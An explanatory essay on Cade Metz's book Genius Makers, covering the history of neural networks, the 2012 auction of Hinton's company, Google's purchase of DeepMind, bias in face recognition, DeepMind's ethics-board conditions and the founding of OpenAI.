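# Genius Makers: Cade Metz's book on the people and laboratories behind deep learning

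## What is Genius Makers about, and what does a reader need to know first?

*Genius Makers* (2021), by Cade Metz, is a narrative history of deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples using neural networks. These networks are large webs of simple connected units. Metz, a technology correspondent at The New York Times, follows the researchers who held on to the idea when most of their field had dropped it, and the companies that later competed to hire them. The two main figures are Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born professor at the University of Toronto, and Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and neuroscientist who co-founded the London laboratory DeepMind.

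Dutton published *Genius Makers*, Metz's first book, in the United States on March 16, 2021, as a 384-page hardback. Random House Business brought out a British edition two days later, and an American paperback followed in February 2022. Metz grew up in Raleigh, North Carolina, where his father was an engineer and programmer at IBM. He majored in English at Duke University and took some computer science courses. Before joining the Times, he worked as a fact-checker at PC Magazine, as US editor of the technology news site The Register and as a senior staff writer at Wired. He told Times Higher Education, in a profile printed with John Gilbey's 2021 review of the book, that he was at Wired when he first came across the people he would write about.

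### The match in Seoul and the making of the book

In March 2016, while still at Wired, Metz traveled to Seoul to watch AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, play five games of Go against Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles. Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Metz told Chantal Allam of WRAL TechWire that even experts had thought a machine was decades away from beating the best humans at it.

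AlphaGo won 4–1. Seth Stern explains in The Christian Science Monitor's *Machines that learn* that its developers had fed 30 million Go moves into a neural network, and the program had then played millions of games against itself to find out which moves worked. In its account of the match, Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, highlighted AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game and Lee's move 78 in the fourth, the only game he won. According to the company's data, each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Google also cautioned that it was still a long way from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can.

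Metz started on the book when he got home. He expected Hassabis, who had led the team in Seoul, to be a central figure. Hassabis is one, but Hinton became the main character as the cast grew. Hinton has a back injury that keeps him from sitting down, so he cannot drive or take an ordinary flight. Metz told Allam that the injury became a metaphor for the whole story, in which a man keeps going through decades of great inconvenience.

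Metz drew on more than 400 interviews over eight years, according to Gilbey. Calum Chace's review gives 400 over eight years for Wired and The New York Times, plus another 100 specifically for the book. The two counts may be consistent, since Gilbey gives only a minimum. If Chace is right, most of the interviews were ordinary reporting, and some must have taken place before Metz planned to write a book.

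Metz described how he reported the book in *Cade Metz*, an episode of the Gradient Dissent podcast. Employees of large companies often would not talk at first, so he spent years collecting stories from other people, taking them back to the reluctant sources and asking what else there was. He checked important scenes with several of the people involved, and he tried to keep some distance even from sources he had come to know well. He said he did not want to judge who was right about AGI, and he took it as a good sign that an early review and the podcast's host had drawn opposite conclusions from his ending.

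Metz writes in the acknowledgments (page 314) that his subject is the people building the technology, not the technology itself. This focus makes the book easy to read, but a newcomer will need some technical background from elsewhere.

### How the book is arranged

Metz opens with a prologue set in December 2012, "The Man Who Didn't Sit Down", and divides the 21 chapters that follow into four parts. Part 1, "A New Kind of Machine", runs from the neural networks of the 1950s to Google's purchase of DeepMind. Part 2, "Who Owns Intelligence?", follows the contest among companies for researchers and covers AlphaGo midway through. Part 3, "Turmoil", is about what went wrong or might go wrong: fabricated images, racial bias in image recognition, military contracts, rivalry with China, and Facebook's trouble with disinformation. Part 4, "Humans Are Underrated", is mostly argument about the future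 and includes a chapter on belief in AGI titled "Religion". A timeline, a list of "The Players" and about thirty pages of notes follow the text.

The timeline and the list are useful because, as Gilbey observes, the book is arranged by theme and not strictly in chronological order. Chace finds five phases in the story: the defeat of the first neural networks, Hinton's three decades of persistence, the breakthrough of 2012, the disarray over fake news and biased algorithms, and a partial recovery when language systems improved. Metz does not organize the book by these phases.

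### How a neural network learns

Suppose a machine has two light sensors, one over the left half of a card and one over the right. Each sensor reads 1 if there is a black mark under it and 0 if there is none. The machine multiplies each reading by a number, called a weight, and adds the results. If the total is above zero, it outputs "right". Otherwise it outputs "left".

The weights start at arbitrary values, here 2 for the left sensor and −1 for the right. Whenever the machine gets a card wrong, it changes the weight of the sensor that detected the mark, lowering it by 1 if the answer should have been "left" and raising it by 1 if it should have been "right".

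| Mark on card | Weights (left, right) | Total | Answer | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2, −1 | 2 | "right" (wrong) | left weight falls to 1 |
| Right | 1, −1 | −1 | "left" (wrong) | right weight rises to 0 |
| Left | 1, 0 | 1 | "right" (wrong) | left weight falls to 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 0 | "left" (wrong) | right weight rises to 1 |
| Left | 0, 1 | 0 | "left" (correct) | none |
| Right | 0, 1 | 1 | "right" (correct) | none |

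From the fifth card on, the machine makes no more mistakes. A person told it only whether each answer was correct, and nobody gave it a rule for telling the cards apart.

In symbolic AI, the rival approach, people write the rules themselves. For these cards a programmer would write something like "if there is a mark on the right, answer 'right'", which takes a minute and never fails. Such a rule is also easier to read and fix than the weights of a large network, which are a long list of numbers. Symbolic AI has difficulty with tasks that people can do but can't explain. For example, nobody has managed to write rules for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph that work for every pose, breed and kind of lighting.

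Deep learning uses networks with many layers, in which each layer's results become the next layer's input. This complicates the correction step, because a wrong answer might be due to any of millions of weights, most of them far from the output. The usual solution is an algorithm called backpropagation, which works backward from the error and calculates how a slight change to each weight would have affected the result. The program then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this with the next examples.

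### Rosenblatt, Minsky and the lean decades

The card-sorting task closely resembles a real demonstration that opens Metz's first chapter. On July 7, 1958, Frank Rosenblatt, a 29-year-old Cornell researcher trained in psychology, showed reporters and Navy officials a system he called the Perceptron. It ran as a simulation on a $2 million IBM computer at the US Weather Bureau in Washington. After about fifty cards, it could nearly always tell whether the mark was on the left or the right. The New York Times reported the next day that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence".

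In 1960 Rosenblatt finished a purpose-built machine, the Mark I, with 400 light sensors in place of a camera's film. It learned to recognize printed letters as a technician told it whether each answer was right. To prove that the skill was learned, Rosenblatt would pull out some wires and reconnect them. The machine's accuracy would drop, then recover with more practice. But it read printed letters only moderately well and could not read handwriting. Rosenblatt later blamed the press for exaggerated claims about his work, but Metz said on Gradient Dissent that Rosenblatt had clearly made inflated claims himself and that reporters had simply passed them on.

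Marvin Minsky, who had attended the same New York high school as Rosenblatt, became his most important critic. As a Harvard undergraduate, Minsky had built what may have been the first neural network. In 1956 he took part in the Dartmouth conference that established AI as a field, and by the mid-1960s he doubted that neural networks could handle more than simple tasks. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about the limits of such machines.

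A machine with two sensors and one layer of weights illustrates one of those limits. Suppose it should respond when exactly one of two spots is black, and it responds whenever the weights for the black spots add up to more than a threshold t. When both spots are white, the total is 0 and the machine should not respond, so t cannot be negative. Either black spot alone should trigger a response, so each weight must exceed t. The two weights together then exceed 2t, which is at least t, so the machine wrongly responds when both spots are black. No choice of weights avoids this error. Adding a second layer does, but researchers at the time had no good general method for training one.

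Metz writes that by the early 1970s the idea of neural networks was "all but dead". Chace thinks Metz's account makes Minsky something of a villain. Minsky's mathematics was correct, but the wider conclusion that neural networks in general had no future turned out to be wrong.

Hinton took up neural networks in the early 1970s, when interest in them was at its lowest. Interest revived in the 1980s, after several research groups discovered that backpropagation could train more than one layer. According to The Christian Science Monitor's account of the book, by 1991 one neural network could learn the connections in a family tree and another could drive a Chevrolet from Pittsburgh to Erie, Pennsylvania. But networks with many layers, which should have been the most powerful, were very hard to train, and many researchers concluded that trying to train them was hopeless.

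Hinton carried on, as did Yann LeCun, who had developed networks for reading handwritten digits, and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. Lauren Finkle, writing for the AI podcast of the chipmaker Nvidia, says the group bet their careers on a technology that others had long dismissed. Lukas Biewald, the host of Gradient Dissent, was at Stanford's AI laboratory in 2003 and 2004 and remembers colleagues there regarding neural networks as hype, not something for serious people. Around 2012 the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

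### AlexNet

The result that changed most minds came from an image-recognition contest in 2012, which Hinton entered with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes their network. They called the network SuperVision, but it became known as AlexNet because engineers at Google named systems after the people who built them. One of those engineers, Wojciech Zaremba, had built a version that colleagues called WojNet until Hinton's group arrived and objected that Krizhevsky had built the original.

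The contest drew on ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million labeled photographs. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had gathered the photographs from the web and paid online workers to label them. Contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million of the images, in 1,000 categories. A program made five guesses for each test image, and it made an error if none of them was the correct label. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 percent, and the runner-up's was 26.2 percent.

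The winning figure came from averaging seven networks, two of which had extra training on the whole of ImageNet. A single network had an error rate of 18.2 percent, still eight points better than the runner-up, which also averaged several programs. So the averaging does not explain the gap.

Krizhevsky and colleagues used a convolutional network, a design associated with LeCun in which small pattern detectors scan the whole image. Theirs had eight layers of weights and 60 million adjustable numbers. They trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which were made for video games. They shortened training by using a simpler formula for the units' output, which made training six times faster in a test on a smaller network. To keep the network from memorizing its training images, they showed it shifted and mirrored copies, and they switched off a random half of the units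 in two of the layers at each step so that no unit could depend on particular others.

In a later reprint, the three wrote that the approach had failed in the 1980s because deep networks needed far more labeled data and "hugely more computation" than anyone had then. Their original experiments had already suggested this, since the results kept improving as the network grew and trained for longer. This was very good news for a company such as Google, which had plenty of images and computers.

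Such companies lacked people who knew how to train deep networks. The images were available to researchers, anyone could buy the graphics cards, and the team had published its code, but training still took a lot of practical judgment. For example, Krizhevsky and colleagues adjusted the learning rate by hand during training, and found by trial that the network would not learn well without a small penalty on large weights. Few researchers had this kind of experience, because for years there had been little reason to acquire it. Stern, in The Christian Science Monitor, compares the money and urgency of the recruiting that followed to the pursuit of top football prospects. Google paid $44 million for DNNresearch, a company with no products formed by the three men behind AlexNet.

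## How does the book tell the sales of Hinton's company and DeepMind?

Metz opens the book with how Hinton and his two students came to join Google, an anecdote Finkle calls his favorite. In December 2012 the three auctioned their company, DNNresearch, from a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe during the field's main annual conference (then called NIPS, now NeurIPS). Google won, and thirteen months later it bought DeepMind, one of the companies it had outbid. Since the book came out, Hinton has told his side again in several interviews and Hassabis has told his to a biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, so readers can check much of what Metz wrote.

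### The auction at Lake Tahoe

Hinton gives a detailed account of the sale in *Five Decades of Neural Networks with Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), an interview for Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*. After his group's success with speech and then with images, large companies started asking to buy, fund or hire the three researchers. According to a summary of the book by the service Aibrary, Metz says that Baidu, the Chinese search company, made the first offer, $12 million. Hinton realized that the work was probably valuable but had no idea how valuable. Craig Boutilier, a Toronto colleague and an expert on auctions, advised him to hold one. A seller who has to name a price can easily set it far too low, whereas competing buyers will push it up.

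The three researchers needed something to sell, so they incorporated DNNresearch. Hinton told Mitchell that its only function was an "acqui-hire", the purchase of a company to get its staff. He explained why in a public conversation with Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, at NeurIPS in 2025. He said companies have acquisition money and salary money, and "one's 10 times bigger than the other", as TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean* quotes him.

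Hinton also wanted a large sum to provide for his son, who has learning difficulties. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said he needed several million dollars to be sure that his son would never end up on the street. He could not earn that as a professor, and an online course he had taught in the hope of making money had made none, so his remaining option was to sell himself to a big company. Money had mattered less to him when he was younger. When Carnegie Mellon offered him a job in the 1980s, he told the head of department to set the salary, and later discovered that he was earning $10,000 less than the next lowest-paid professor.

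Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid for Hinton's company. According to an online summary of Metz's book, they bid by email, and each new bid had to beat the last by at least $1 million. Hinton remembers gamblers playing slot machines on the ground floor, with lights flashing whenever somebody won a thousand dollars, while upstairs the price rose by a million at a time. DeepMind dropped out fairly early.

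Hinton and his two students stopped the auction themselves at $44 million. Hinton told Mitchell that they could not imagine any more money being useful, and that they began to care more about whom they would work for. Hinton could not fly at the time, so he could not have gone to China. He had spent the summer of 2012 at Google under Dean, as a "64-year-old intern" in Jacobs's words in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*, and had liked the group very much. The three told Baidu that they had received an offer they couldn't refuse, which Hinton says was the chance to work with Dean.

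In an ordinary rising auction, the price stops slightly above the most the second-highest bidder will pay. Hinton stopped this one early, so we know only that Google was willing to pay at least $44 million, and nobody knows how high Baidu would have gone. Hinton had also just spent a summer at Google, an advantage rivals couldn't match by bidding more. The Los Angeles Times review, *AI's humble beginnings and potentially sinister future* (2021), gives the price as $43 million, which is probably a mistake, since Hinton and the other reviewers all say $44 million.

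None of this was public at first. The University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) announced the sale on March 12 without giving a price or mentioning an auction. It said that Krizhevsky and Sutskever would move to Google and that Hinton would divide his time between Google and the university. The deal would also support his graduate students there, and Google had recently given his group $600,000 for work on neural networks. A news report the next day, *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013), said that Google did not disclose the price and described DNNresearch as a specialist in getting machines to understand what people are trying to say.

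The evidence for what happened in the hotel therefore comes mostly from Metz and Hinton. Hinton's interviews support the book on the four bidders, the $1 million raises and the final price. But he is the book's main character and probably one of its main sources for this scene, so his agreement shows mainly that he tells the story consistently. He also misremembers small details. He told Mitchell that he and Krizhevsky had set up the company, but he included Sutskever when he spoke to Bartlett, as the university did in 2013. He described Boutilier as head of the computer science department, a post that Sven Dickinson held by the time of the announcement. Metz is the only source for Baidu's $12 million offer and the use of email.

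### Google, Facebook and Musk pursue DeepMind

Mallaby (2026) gives a fuller account of DeepMind's sale than Metz does. *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him. It also draws on the accounts of people with reason to be less kind, including Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who has since fallen out with Hassabis, and Ilya Sutskever, who left Google for the rival laboratory OpenAI.

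DeepMind sold because it was running short of money. *Book review*, a review of Mallaby's book on the forum LessWrong, says that the investor Peter Thiel had backed the company in 2010, partly because almost nobody else believed in the idea. By late 2012 Thiel would not invest more because he thought it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis was not enthusiastic about joining Google, but he disliked spending time on fundraising.

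Elon Musk, another investor, may have drawn Google's attention to DeepMind by boasting about his stake to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) quotes the technology site Re/code as saying that Page led the deal himself. Musk then tried to buy DeepMind, and Hassabis turned him down too.

Facebook offered more money for DeepMind than Google did. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis sounded out Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, over dinner and decided against him because Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. The story flatters Hassabis by suggesting that he cared more about a buyer's understanding of AI than about money, but it fits quite well with what Facebook did next. In March 2014 the company agreed to pay about $2 billion for Oculus, a maker of virtual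 reality headsets, roughly three times what Google had paid for DeepMind.

Zuckerberg was interested in AI, however. In December 2013, a month before Google's purchase of DeepMind became public, Facebook hired Yann LeCun to start and run an AI laboratory, and LeCun kept a part-time professorship at New York University. Hiring a well-known leader and letting him recruit the staff was cheaper than buying an existing team, as Google did, but a new laboratory takes time to build.

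In *Book review*'s reading of Mallaby, computing power decided the matter for Hassabis, because Google could credibly promise enough of it. Musk had no such resources of his own, and it was doubtful that he could raise the money without Thiel. The founders also attached safety conditions to the sale, including an ethics board. The reviewer notes that sources conflict on whether Google or Musk offered DeepMind more independence, and that Mallaby says little about why Hassabis rejected Musk.

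Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) concludes from Mallaby's book that Hassabis was right that DeepMind needed a rich parent, since the rival laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic were still scrambling for the kind of money that Google had. The LessWrong reviewer is less sure and points to the same two companies as evidence that a laboratory could raise enough on its own, though with difficulty. Neither company existed in 2014, and Hassabis had just watched one of his early backers withdraw.

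### What Google paid per person

Google had little to examine before it bought DeepMind. According to a report relayed by Slashdot, a technology news site, DeepMind's website was a single page describing "a cutting edge artificial intelligence company". Dean inspected the company's code, a sensible precaution because there was no product to try.

Google confirmed in January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind but declined to give a price. The technology site Re/code reported $400 million. Another, The Information, reported more than $500 million and about 75 employees as of December. Metz's later figure, as Chace reports it, is $650 million for a company with 50 employees and no revenue. That price is consistent with The Information's but not with Re/code's.

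The price per person depends heavily on which price and which headcount one accepts:

| Purchase | Price | People counted | Price per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNNresearch | $44 million | 3 researchers | $14.7 million |
| DeepMind | $650 million | 50 employees (Metz) | $13 million |
| DeepMind | $650 million | 75 employees (The Information) | $8.7 million |
| DeepMind | Over $500 million (The Information) | 75 employees (The Information) | $6.7 million or more |
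| DeepMind | $400 million (Re/code) | 75 employees (The Information) | $5.3 million |

By Metz's figures, Google paid slightly less per head for DeepMind than for Hinton's company, DNNresearch. But everyone at DNNresearch was a researcher, and if DeepMind's 50 employees included other staff, Google paid more than $13 million for each DeepMind researcher. Both deals also included existing work. Hinton told Bartlett that Google acquired the technology behind AlexNet "and some other technology", and DeepMind came with several years of work.

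These sums are far above what it cost to employ such people. John Thornhill, in the Financial Times' *Genius Makers, by Cade Metz*, puts DeepMind's staff costs under Google at about $371,000 per employee a year. At that rate, $13 million would have covered one employee for 35 years. The premium makes sense if Google was paying to get a team that already worked well together and to keep it away from Facebook.

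### Two laboratories in one company

From 2014, Google owned two deep learning groups. Hinton and his students worked in Google Brain, the group Dean led in California. DeepMind stayed in London under Hassabis, who had earlier bid against Google for Hinton's team.

Google Brain was close to Google's products and computers. Its researchers had an informal rule, "bigger model, more data, more compute", according to TeamDay. In the spring of 2014, researchers asked the company for 40,000 graphics processors, the type of chip that Krizhevsky had used to train AlexNet. Management balked at first but then spent $130 million on them, about three times the price of DNNresearch. V. "Juggy" Jagannathan, an AI specialist who retells Metz's account in 3M's *AI Talk*, thinks the purchase completely changed the course of deep learning at Google.

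DeepMind's culture was more academic. Hassabis thinks of himself as a pure scientist, and *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". Google Brain's rule about bigger models would have invited the same complaint. Around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much networks would improve simply by growing, and it fell behind for a while. Around 2017 Hassabis was also at odds with Sundar Pichai, by then Google's chief executive. Pichai seems to have had a more modest view of what AI would become. Google's founders thought more like Hassabis, but they were no longer active enough in the company to counter Pichai.

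A company can gain from having two groups try different approaches to the same problem, but it pays twice for similar work, and its best people may spend their efforts competing with each other. Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind in 2023, when outside competition had made the duplication hard to justify, and put Hassabis in charge. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), he moved researchers onto shared code and set up "strike teams" to work toward a defined result, a method DeepMind had borrowed from video game development. The need for these changes suggests that the two groups had done much of their earlier work separately. Within two and a half years of the merger, Google's Gemini models were beating OpenAI's on benchmarks.

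### Did the auction start the race for talent?

Jagannathan concludes from Metz's book that the auction showed large technology companies starting to recognize the importance of deep learning, and that "then the race was on". The timeline fits this account, since Facebook hired LeCun a year after the auction, Google bought DeepMind a month after that, and the order for 40,000 processors followed in the spring. Thornhill writes that top researchers could soon earn salaries comparable to those of NFL quarterbacks.

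Much of this was already under way before December 2012. Deep networks had worked for speech recognition before they worked for images, partly because speech researchers had large collections of examples, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, had helped create. Hinton told Mitchell that researchers at Toronto, IBM, Google and Microsoft had published a joint paper on the method. AlexNet convinced these companies that it could work for more than speech. Hinton's group held the auction because it had already received offers. Thiel was already calling the field too expensive and too mainstream by late 2012, which suggests that the race had begun.

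But not every company was interested. Hinton had once offered to have an intern deliver better speech recognition to Research in Motion, the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry, for free. The company replied that it wasn't interested in speech recognition, TeamDay reports. Dean joked that the company didn't need it because its phones had a keyboard.

AlexNet therefore probably caused both the auction and much of the hiring that followed, and the hiring would have come without the auction. But the companies that took part in the auction learned that a few deep learning researchers could be worth tens of millions of dollars. That cannot explain everything that happened in the next two years, because the public did not know the price and Facebook had not bid. DeepMind had bid but dropped out early, and it may not have known the final price when it came to sell itself, but its founders had seen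 how such bidding went.

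## How does the book treat early fears about advanced AI?

*Genius Makers* covers two kinds of worry about AI. One is the harm that people can do with existing systems, through biased image recognition, faked video, surveillance and weapons. The other is that a future AGI will escape human control. According to Metz (page 116), DeepMind's founders wanted a buyer to promise that nobody would use their technology for military purposes and that an independent ethics board would oversee their AGI, whenever it arrived. These promises correspond roughly to the two worries. The Los Angeles Times reviewer thinks Metz treats believers in AGI fairly but clearly sides with those who would rather deal with the present harms.

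### Harm from systems already in use

Metz's main example of present harm is image recognition that fails Black people. *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021), an article adapted from the book, begins the history in June 2015, when Jacky Alciné, a software engineer in Brooklyn, opened Google Photos and found more than 80 pictures of a Black friend in a folder called "gorillas". The easiest fix was to remove "gorilla" as a category, which did not make the network better at recognizing people.

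In 2017 Deborah Raji, who worked at the New York startup Clarifai, looked through the faces the company used to train its recognition software. More than 80 percent were white, and more than 70 percent of those were male. Training reduces the total error across all the examples, so a network can do badly on a small group without adding much to that total.

Clarifai's pornography filter was learning to classify Black people as pornographic. The company had trained it on pornography and harmless stock photos, and white people dominated the stock photos but not the pornography, so skin color helped the network guess the right label. Adding more pictures from the same two sources would not have fixed the problem.

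Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who later joined Google, tested commercial services that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate was about 1 percent for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women it was about 21 percent with Microsoft's service and 35 percent with IBM's. Buolamwini and Raji later found that Amazon's service mistook darker-skinned women for men 31 percent of the time and made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

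An Amazon executive objected that the tests did not match how customers were supposed to use the service. He had a point, since guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a police photograph, and the study did not measure how often the police would misidentify someone. In June 2020, Amazon nevertheless barred the police from using the technology for at least a year.

Gebru and her Google colleague Margaret Mitchell blamed such failures partly on who built the systems. At the field's main conference in 2016, Gebru counted six other Black people among more than 5,500 attendees. She wrote on Facebook afterward that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" but about groupthink, insularity and arrogance among AI researchers. Mitchell, then at Microsoft, told Bloomberg that AI had a "sea of dudes" problem, and estimated that in five years she had worked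 with hundreds of men and about ten women.

Metz agrees with them, and argues that Clarifai's staff overlooked the bias because most of those choosing the data were white men. Raji's experience supports this, though it is one person's account of one company. Hiring people from more varied backgrounds also helps only if managers listen to them. In late 2020 a Google manager told Gebru to withdraw a paper on bias in language systems or remove the Google employees' names from it. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) names the manager as Megan Kacholia. Gebru said she would resign unless the company explained why. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but she says it fired her. In February 2021, a month before the book came out, Google dismissed Mitchell, who had searched her own email for material to defend Gebru. Jeff Dean said Mitchell had broken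 the company's code of conduct and security policies.

Metz covers other present dangers more briefly. Ian Goodfellow, the researcher who invented a method behind many faked images, says AI is opening doors and "we don't really know what's on the other side" (page 211). Researchers found that a few Post-it notes on a stop sign could keep a driverless car from detecting it (page 212). The Chinese government was already using face recognition to track people's movements.

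### What became of DeepMind's two conditions

In the book, Hassabis regards superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people, as possible and perhaps dangerous but "still many years away". *Robotic futures* (Fallows, 2021) quotes the passage, in which Hassabis says people should use the "downtime" to prepare for the decades ahead. This explains why he wanted an ethics board for a technology that did not exist, although such a board is useful only if it lasts until the technology arrives.

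Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) confirm both conditions in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times reconstruction based on interviews with more than 80 people. They add that Facebook would not agree to the conditions. That refusal may have counted against Facebook as much as Zuckerberg's limited interest in AI did. Google probably found the promises easy to make, because AGI seemed far off and the ban on military use of DeepMind's technology did not restrict the rest of Google.

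Google later used that freedom to join Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone video. In 2018, after employees protested, it decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building weapons. The following year it appointed an outside council of eight, unrelated to DeepMind's board, to advise on such questions. According to ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*, the company shut the council down almost at once, after a dispute over one member's social views.

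The ban on military use of DeepMind's technology had lost its force by December 2025. A ban covering only DeepMind's technology made little sense after Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons in a statement that Hassabis co-wrote. That December the Pentagon launched an AI platform for its staff, with Google DeepMind's Gemini as the first model.

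Metz and colleagues report that DeepMind's ethics board first met on August 14, 2015, in a conference room next to Elon Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk attended although he no longer had a stake in DeepMind. Years later, the public still did not know who sat on the board or what it could decide.

DeepMind's managers meanwhile sought more independence by other means, including a partial spinout and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021, a few weeks after the book appeared. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019, and Google had little reason to give up control of something so expensive. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work, which is not what the founders had asked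 for.

Mallaby records that several other attempts at outside control failed, including a review panel for DeepMind's health projects. According to The Wire's summary of Mallaby's book, Hassabis concedes that he has given up on formal mechanisms and will try to be in the room when people make the decisions. His place in the room may now be less secure. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reports that he has given up the title of DeepMind chief executive and that nobody will replace him in that role. Google described the change as an expanded role in science and long-term strategy. Three DeepMind engineers told the magazine that the laboratory was losing independence and that power was moving from London to California.

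### Fear, rivalry and the founding of OpenAI

Musk's alarm about AI came partly from Hassabis. Around 2012 the two had lunch at SpaceX, and Musk said he wanted to colonize Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not considered this, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. He lost that position when Google bought the company, and *Genius Makers* shows him repeatedly warning in public about superintelligence.

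Musk also fell out with Larry Page. Metz and colleagues place the quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday party, in California's Napa Valley in July 2015. Page said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over digital life. The reporters spoke to two people who were at the party, so the story does not depend on Musk alone.

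Musk gave a harsher version in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes him as saying that Page thought it would be fine for AI to wipe out all humans as long as AI survived. Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026) reports that Musk also told the jury that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'".

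The quarrel cannot be the whole reason if it took place in July. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages made public through the lawsuit and by OpenAI, includes the email. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit. On June 24 he sent a plan for a first team of seven to ten people and a governing board of five, and Musk replied, "Agree on all." The quarrel may have made Musk more determined, but he had already accepted the plan.

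The dinner described in most accounts also came after these emails. *How OpenAI lost Musk and took aim at "something magical"* (Rivlin, 2025) traces the idea to a meeting at the Rosewood hotel a few weeks after the quarrel. *Book excerpt* (Hao, 2025), from Hao's book *Empire of AI*, describes a private dinner that summer to which Altman had invited the guests. Altman probably used the dinner to win researchers over to a project he and Musk had already discussed.

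OpenAI most wanted to recruit Ilya Sutskever, who had joined Google through the sale of DNNresearch. Rivlin reports that OpenAI offered him $1.9 million a year plus stock. Its standard first offer to the founding team was $175,000, which it raised by $100,000 the day after its launch. On launch day, December 11, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers" and was cornering people at the NIPS conference. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a solid yes, and Altman said he had.

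Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again after Sutskever's move, and Mollman (2023) also considers the recruitment a major cause of the break. Metz and colleagues report that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party, months before Sutskever's move. It is therefore unclear whether the friendship ended over their disagreement about humanity's future or over Sutskever's recruitment.

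The email archive contains the same mixture. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would lose unless it hired the best people in the world. He thought DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. Sutskever was calmer and replied that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing.

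Altman argued that if someone was going to build AGI anyway, it would be better for careful people to build it first. A laboratory at the frontier can decide how to build its systems and when to release them, but any group that trusts itself can reason the same way, and each new competitor leaves the others less time for caution. OpenAI also promised openness, so that no single company would control the technology. In January 2016 someone wrote to Musk that giving AI away might make the world less safe. Sutskever answered that OpenAI could share less as AGI came closer, and that sharing everything helped with recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed. In 2021 about 15 people who thought OpenAI had become too commercial left to start Anthropic, adding another competitor for much the same reason Altman had given.

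Musk had left OpenAI by then. OpenAI says he left in 2018 because he could not have majority ownership and full control, and Rivlin gives a similar account. Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and his colleagues of betraying the nonprofit. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a jury took two hours in May 2026 to find that he had sued too late, and that the judge agreed. The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

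### Belief in AGI as a religion

Metz calls his chapter on believers in AGI "Religion". The comparison comes from the roboticist Sergey Levine (page 290), who thought belief in AGI required a leap of faith and was "something like a religion", though it also drove some researchers forward.

In 2021 there were good reasons to see belief in AGI as a kind of faith. Nobody had a design for AGI, and researchers did not agree on what would count as one. By Chace's reading of the book, Hassabis thought it might arrive by the end of the century and Altman perhaps within a couple of decades, dates too distant to test. The field had also made such promises since Rosenblatt's Perceptron in 1958. Page's utopia and Musk's doom resemble heaven and the apocalypse, and Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on driverless cars, had even founded a church called Way of the Future. He closed it in February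 2021 and gave away its last $172,000 or so, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. He announced a revival in 2023. His church is weak evidence about the field, however, because few researchers worshipped AI.

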